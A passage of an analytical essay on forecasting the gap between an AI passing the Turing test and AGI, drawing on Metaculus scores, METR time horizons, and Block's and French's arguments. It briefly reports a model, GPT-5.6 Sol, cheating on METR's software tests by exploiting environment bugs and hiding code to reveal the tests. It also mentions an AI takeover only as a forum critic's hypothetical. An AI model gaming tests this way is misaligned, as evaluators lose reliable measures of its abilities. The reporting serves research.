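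The poor one-year score comes from only 13 questions. Metaculus also calculates its own prediction, which gives more weight to people with better records, and it scored better on the same questions, at 0.107. The crowd's answers therefore contained useful information that the simple community median did not capture. The 1.3-year lag is also a community median, so it may have the same weakness.

Metaculus defended its record with a larger review of 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about dates or quantities. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.207 on the yes-or-no questions, which is slightly better than chance. A forecaster would score about the same by giving every event a 70 per cent probability if 70 per cent of the events happened.

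For dates and quantities, the review used the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast distribution with the actual result and, like the Brier score, is lower for better forecasts. The crowd scored 0.096, and Metaculus argues that luck is a less likely explanation for this result than for the Brier score. This result is also more relevant than the Brier score here, because the lag is a quantity. But according to the review, success on questions about computer hardware and similar topics may not be enough to forecast AGI. Someone could predict next year's chips very well without knowing how much further AI has to go.

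The questions that get scored are also a biased sample. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed a Metaculus tournament on AI progress that had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. The questions with the longest horizons, which are the most like a forecast of AGI, had not yet resolved.

Past errors don't suggest an obvious correction. Open Philanthropy summarises a 2021 analysis that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. Soon afterwards, the same site's AGI medians moved earlier by many years because progress was faster than people had expected. Since the crowd hasn't leaned consistently one way, the sensible adjustment is to widen the range rather than lengthen or shorten the lag.

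Grilo notes that when the research organisation Epoch combined several judgement-based AGI forecasts, it gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23, more than AI Impacts but less than Samotsvety. That seems about right for Metaculus's main AGI questions, but the lag question deserves less weight.

### Particular problems with the 1.3-year figure

Forty-one forecasters are few for a Metaculus question, but not for one about what happens around AGI. Several Metaculus questions about the world five years after AGI have between 17 and 41 forecasters. In a group that small, a few people can shift the median, and one enthusiast for rapid progress who recruits some friends can shift it a lot.

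Many of the predictions may also be years old, since forecasters don't have to revise them and the question opened before the release of GPT-3. Another question on the same site, about whether an AI can pass a "laugh test", suggests that outdated predictions are common. In October 2025 it had 96 forecasters and a lower quartile of 20 December 2024, so at least a quarter of the probability lay on dates ten months or more in the past.

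The lag question will soon offer a clearer test of whether its forecasters are paying attention. By November 2026, more than 1.6 years had passed since Jones and Bergen's first results. Anyone who accepts those results as a pass and doesn't think AGI has arrived has to rule out the median lag of 1.3 years. If the median stays there, most of the 41 forecasters either don't accept the results as a pass or have stopped following the question.

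Forecasters have little reason to revisit the question. Metaculus may not settle it until 2075, when someone who was 30 at its opening would be 85. One of the site's scores depends on a forecaster's prediction at a set moment, which for this question was 9 May 2020, two days after it opened, so revising an answer in 2026 can't improve that score. The rewards may also favour predictions of short lags, because someone who correctly predicts a lag of one year can collect the points decades before someone who correctly predicts forty.

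The 2022 tournament tried to solve this problem with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say, so scoring doesn't have to wait for the event itself. This gives participants a reason to think hard about distant questions, but it can't correct a mistake that all the skilled forecasters share.

The most serious problem is that people disagree about when the lag began. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, sorts opinion on language models and the Turing test into three camps. Some people think the models have passed and show signs of intelligence, some think they have passed without being intelligent, and some think they haven't passed. The first two camps can agree on a start date, but the third thinks the lag hasn't started.

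Even if everyone agreed that AGI had arrived on 1 January 2028, the lag would depend on which result counted as passing the Turing test. It would be about 2.8 years if the five-minute results of March 2025 counted, and 1.6 years if the pass dated from May 2026. If Metaculus accepted only a contest with expert judges, and the first machine to win one was the AGI itself, the lag would be zero. The possible lags therefore differ by nearly three years, about twice the gap between the 41 forecasters' quartiles in the narrower of the two copies.

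## Why might the lag be short, long or negative?

Forecasts of the lag range from about a year to several decades, partly because people disagree about what passing the test would prove. If determined judges can expose any missing ability by asking about it, a machine that passes has little left to acquire, and AGI should follow soon. If a machine can pass by imitating people for a few minutes, most of the work towards AGI may remain, and the lag could be long. If judges can recognise a machine by traits unrelated to its abilities, AGI could arrive before any machine passes, making the lag negative.

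### Judges who can ask anything

Developers can train a system for a benchmark's fixed set of problems, as they did with Winograd schemas. But a judge in an unrestricted test can ask for a proof, then a joke, then advice about a family quarrel, and can keep returning to the weakest answer. A machine that withstood this questioning for long enough would need something close to general ability. Even the cognitive scientist Robert French, a critic of the test, agrees in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that any machine able to pass would have to be intelligent.

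The argument works only if judges use their freedom to test general ability. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, judges mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, so the models that passed didn't have to show much general ability. Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test, with two hours of questioning by expert judges, would come far closer to what the argument assumes.

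A harder test also shortens the lag without bringing AGI nearer, because machines pass it later. Suppose a machine passes the silver test in 2026, another passes Barnett's test in 2029, and AGI arrives in 2031. The lag is then five years from the silver test and two from Barnett's.

The argument also depends on the definition of AGI. It is strongest if AGI means the ability to do intellectual work at a keyboard, and much weaker if AGI includes robotic skill, because a judge can ask a machine how to assemble a model car but can't watch it do so.

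### AI that speeds up AI research

The lag could also be short if progress after the test is fast. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. But METR had changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the assessment and was not confident in this conclusion.

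A constant doubling of the pace is less dramatic than it sounds. If the work remaining after the silver test would have taken ten years at the old pace, it would take five at twice the pace. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3 times, it would take 7.7 and 3.3 years. For the lag to shrink to a year or two, the speed-up has to keep growing. If research starts at *s* times the old pace and the pace doubles every year, then *T* years of research produce

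*s*(2<sup>*T*</sup> − 1) / ln 2

years of progress at the old pace. With *s* equal to 2, ten years of progress take about 2.2 years. The yearly doubling is only an assumption, since METR's estimate doesn't establish how the speed-up will change.

Any work that AI can't speed up sets a minimum length for the lag. If developers need two years to build robots and try them out in real workplaces, the lag is at least two years, however quickly they finish everything else.

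METR's estimate could also be wrong in either direction. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

This argument applies to almost any version of the test, because it concerns what happens after the pass, but it is strongest if the pass comes late. The acceleration that METR measured began around October 2025, so a lag that starts in March 2025 includes at least seven months of progress at the old pace. The argument also depends on defining AGI as something developers can reach mainly by improving software.

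### Could a machine pass from memory?

A conversation of a few minutes tests whether a machine can imitate a person, but it reveals little about whether the machine could hold down a job, which takes months of reliable work and a lot of learning along the way. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* gives an extreme example, a hypothetical machine that would pass an hour-long test with no intelligence at all.

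In Block's thought experiment, a large team of programmers lists every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next message, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on until the hour is up.

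The machine answers sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's excellent games don't show that he can play chess.

Nobody could build this machine. Block considers the objection that its programmers would need too many conversations. If there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation has a hundred sentences, they would need about 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument is about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible.

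For the lag, though, whether anyone could build Block's machine matters. The median five-minute conversation in Jones and Bergen's experiments had eight messages, and the median 15-minute one had 22. If each message is one sentence, Block's figure for the number of sentences means the programmers would need 10<sup>120</sup> conversations for the shorter test and 10<sup>330</sup> for the longer one. The LLaMa model that passed both tests stores about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> numbers. Small talk is far more predictable than this calculation assumes, but the gap is so large that the model must have composed most of its replies to conversations it had never seen.

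Block also suggested a more modest machine that is harder to dismiss. Real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that had to do only as well as an ordinary person might manage with a small store of replies and some of ELIZA's tricks. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt gave the model a little help of this kind. They decided in advance who it would pretend to be, much as Block's programmers chose Aunt Bertha. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fooled judges only about half as often, so some of what impressed the judges came from the experimenters.

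*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its inner workings. If so, judges could in principle still rely on behaviour, provided they saw enough of it.

Block's argument is of limited use for forecasting AGI, because most definitions of AGI are about what a system can do. He extends his example to a robot that acts as intelligently as a person in every situation by looking up stored responses. Such a robot would meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter and the criteria in both of Metaculus's questions, regardless of whether it had a mind. The argument is still relevant to test length, because a machine that relies on stored responses needs exponentially more memory as the conversation gets longer. Success in a short test is therefore poor evidence of success in a long one.

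### How long can a machine work unaided?

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure this directly. METR gives models software tasks, times people on the same tasks, and estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops to 50 per cent. It also publishes a horizon for an 80 per cent success rate.

The choice of success rate makes a large difference. METR fits a logistic curve, in which the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

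1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>),

where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is then *h* divided by 4<sup>1/*k*</sup>. If *k* is 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of ten hours, and a 99 per cent horizon of only 24 minutes. An employer who needs something done properly nearly every time would care more about the 24 minutes.

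The table gives METR's 50 per cent horizons. The earlier values come from journalist Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last two from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | Release or test date | Length of task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
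| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours |

GPT-5 fooled 59 per cent of judges in the 15-minute games and had about an even chance of finishing software work that would take a person three hours. This supports the case for a long lag, since a system that can pass for a person in conversation may be able to do only a few hours' work unaided. But the horizon is growing quickly. If AGI requires projects that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, GPT-5 was 9.4 doublings short. At METR's earlier rate of one doubling every four months, closing that gap would take just over three years.

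The recent figures are too imprecise to support much extrapolation. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR publicly stressed how noisy the measurement was. The main difficulty was a shortage of hard tasks, since only five of the 228 in the suite would take a person 16 hours or more.

GPT-5.6 Sol's wide range has another cause, which is cheating. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model tested on the same setup, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR was going to use. Its horizon is 11.3 hours or over 270 hours depending on how METR treats the cheating, and METR considers neither figure reliable.

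In November METR released a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

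The models did much worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made rapid progress in coding and mathematics by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, but they can't easily do the same for choosing a research direction. If progress on judgement stays slow, research automation may not shorten the lag as much as the doubling at Anthropic suggests.

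### Test tasks and real work

Critics doubt that METR's time horizons describe real work at all. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to differences that METR lists between its tasks and real work. A computer scores the original tasks, so they leave little room for value judgements. The model doesn't have to deal with anyone else, rarely has limited resources, and its mistakes seldom have consequences. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He goes too far in claiming that the benchmark reveals almost nothing, since a model that can do a day's programming is plainly more capable than one that can do four minutes'. But his objections are good reasons to expect models to do worse in an office than on the benchmark.

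In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google confirm this. He finds that the tasks AI can handle in real research are far shorter than METR's chart implies. He writes that the length of task OpenAI's agents could manage at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart had predicted.

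OpenAI's figures support his view of the level. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours. The 50 per cent horizon for this work is therefore probably two or three hours, less than a tenth of a working week.

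The length of task the agents can handle at a given success rate has apparently more than doubled since March. They completed 23 per cent of the shorter tasks and 13 per cent of the longer ones then, and they now do better on the longer tasks than they did on the shorter ones. Part of this gain could be unreal, because OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they hand over. Naam's claim about 80 per cent success could still be right if reliability is improving more slowly than the ability to succeed about half the time.

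The agents' ability also varies greatly with the kind of work. They succeed 79 per cent of the time when monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of the time when writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One pre-training specialist thought he was still better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

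The long-lag case therefore needs an easy test and a definition of AGI that includes sustained work. The tasks in both of Metaculus's AGI questions are short, as critics on forecasting forums have complained. An AI could do them all and still be unable to replace an office worker, because none requires it to remember what happened weeks ago or to carry out a long plan. The long-lag case mostly fails under Metaculus's easier definition, weakly general AI, because a machine that had passed the silver test might need only to learn an Atari game.

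### What typing can't show

Physical skill is the clearest omission from a text test. French quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote that nobody expects a robot to "get across a busy street" to win Turing's game. Waymo's cars can now drive across one, but only after years of engineering devoted to driving alone.

General-purpose robots are less advanced. Gemini Robotics 2 can control a humanoid robot's whole body, but that is far short of assembling the model car in Metaculus's stricter question, and even further short of working as a plumber in houses the robot has never seen. Robots also improve more slowly by trial and error. A developer can run thousands of copies of a software agent at once, while a robot has to make each attempt in real time and may break something, unless a simulation is good enough to replace physical practice.

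Robotics could therefore add years to the lag under the stricter question but none under a definition limited to non-physical tasks. One forum critic noted that a system able to automate all knowledge work would transform the economy even if it could not operate a robot's body. The lag under the stricter question would be misleadingly long for someone who wants warning of that change.

### Questions that only a person could answer

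The arguments so far assume that the test comes first. French gave a reason to expect AGI first. He imagined an island whose only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on what flying is, so they devise a "Seagull Test". They watch a real seagull and a machine on two radar screens, and they certify that the machine can fly only if they can never tell which is which. A stone or a soap bubble would rightly fail, but so would a helicopter, a jet and a bat, which can all fly. French argued that Turing's test likewise detects only human intelligence, not intelligence in general.

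He thought judges could use what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on unconscious associations, to expose any machine that had not lived a human life. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". A judge could measure this effect in a group of people the day before the test, then give both players the same task and see whose response times were closer to the group's average.

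If that seems unfair, the judge can ask for opinions instead, such as how good "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, how good "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear, or how good dry leaves are as hiding places. Most people have never considered such questions, but their answers tend to agree because they share a culture and a kind of body. French argued that even a person with eyes on their knees would give themselves away, because riding a bicycle or walking down a crowded corridor would have given them different associations. He also thought nobody could write a rule to exclude such questions, because any broad set of questions depends on the same associations.

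In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) repeated the claim in its strongest form, that no computer without human experience could pass a rigorous test. Turney (2001) replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that a program could find the associations in text. He used a search engine that indexed about 350 million English web pages to count how often a word beginning with "Flu" appeared near "actress", "accountant" or "bear" on pages that also contained a relevant context word, such as "glamorous". He converted the results to a scale of one to ten.

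| "Flugly" as a name for | Pages with a match | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A glamorous actress | 1 of 12,216 | 1 |
| An accountant in a comic film | 4 of 21,682 | 2 |
| A teddy bear | 421 of 508,833 | 10 |

This is the order French had expected, but it is weak evidence. Turney's method always gives the lowest result a one and the highest a ten, so only the order could be wrong, and random guessing would put three items in the right order one time in six. The first two ratings also rest on just five web pages together. A reply from French's side, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, argued that the method failed even on simple questions of this kind because it ignored context and the relations between words, and that a clever judge would still unmask the computer.

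Turney's program was crude, but he was right about the principle. Language models learn associations from far more text, and they now fool most judges for 15 minutes without any physical experience of the world. French's claim is therefore false for tests like the silver test with ordinary judges.

It may still be true of the test he had in mind. His judge compares the players' replies with answers already collected from other people, whereas Jones and Bergen's judges relied on intuition. A judge with such data might have used the consistent difference between GPT-4.5's conversations and people's to identify the model.

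French's argument leads to a negative lag only if the test is this rigorous and AGI means general ability. He suggested judging general intelligence by the capacity to categorise, make analogies and learn new concepts. A machine could do all of these and still never pass his test, just as a jet could never be mistaken for a seagull. Under Samotsvety's definition, such a machine would not be AGI, however capable it was, because it couldn't pass an adversarial Turing test, so the lag would be long or endless.

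### Assistants that give themselves away

A judge can expose an ordinary AI assistant by simpler means. One forum commenter suggested asking how to make chemical weapons. Most people would say they had no idea, while an assistant would explain at length why it couldn't help. The commenter added that this could still be true after AGI arrives. Assistants also tend to say they are AI when asked, and their answers are too knowledgeable and too good to pass as a person's. Block had earlier warned that a good judge might recognise a truly intelligent machine by its "machinish" style.

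These habits mostly result from developers' choices. Rahimov and colleagues' judges found even a tiny model harder to identify once a prompt told it to act human. Developers can remove other habits too. For example, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently without its usual restrictions. A judge who gets a refusal learns that the product's makers trained it to refuse, but learns little about what the same model could do when posing as a human.

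The recorded lag would still be negative if nobody built a system to pass as human before AGI arrived. Companies earn money from assistants that are accurate, careful and open about being machines, and few customers would want one that made spelling mistakes and hid what it knew. Since the Loebner Prize ended, no annual contest has given anyone a reason to build such a system. AI could then be doing much of the world's office work before any system had formally passed the test.

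Samotsvety concede this weakness in their own adversarial test. A forum critic of their forecasts added that AI might become able to take over the world while judges could still tell it from a person. The critic suggested, as one alternative measure, the first year in which world energy use is 30 per cent above the previous record. This would register an AI takeover even if the human economy collapsed, because the AI would presumably use a lot of energy.

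This case for a negative lag holds only if AGI is defined economically and no AI has passed the test yet. It fails for anyone who accepts the 2025 results as a pass, unless they also think AGI had already arrived by then. It also fails under either of Metaculus's definitions of AGI, which include a Turing test among their criteria.

### Would automated research come first?

An exchange in May 2023 combined the ideas of research automation and a negative lag. In *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, the LessWrong user hold_my_fish noted that Metaculus then gave a 25 per cent chance that a system able to win silver and meet the other criteria would exist by July 2024, and found it hard to imagine how. A reader suggested imagining instead how AI could fully automate AI software research by then. The reader argued that this was more important and would soon lead to a silver pass as well,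 because the automated researchers would quickly build a system that could do it.

hold_my_fish agreed that automated research might come first in the long run but thought that July 2024 was even less plausible for it than for silver. A program posing as an ordinary person doesn't have to be a brilliant researcher, because very few people are. Automated research seemed easier in only one way, that the system wouldn't have to hide its abilities. There was also a problem of timing. OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 within six months, so hold_my_fish estimated that it could not be released before September 2024.

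The doubts about July 2024 were justified. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, later than hold_my_fish's earliest date, and no model had passed a test resembling silver by the deadline. When GPT-4.5 passed one in March 2025, researchers were still far from automating their work. If those results count, the reader was wrong about the order, and the system that passed was an existing chatbot with a well-chosen prompt.

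If the silver test requires expert judges, the order is still undecided. Laboratories are putting enormous effort into automating research and very little into disguising a model as a person, so the reader's sequence could still happen. The lag would then depend on what people call AGI. The Indian Express notes that some people treat an AI that can design its own successor without human help as a key sign of AGI. If they date AGI from that achievement, the lag would be negative. If they wait for a system that can do nearly everything people can, automated researchers might produce one that passes the silver test and qualifies as AGI at almost the same time.
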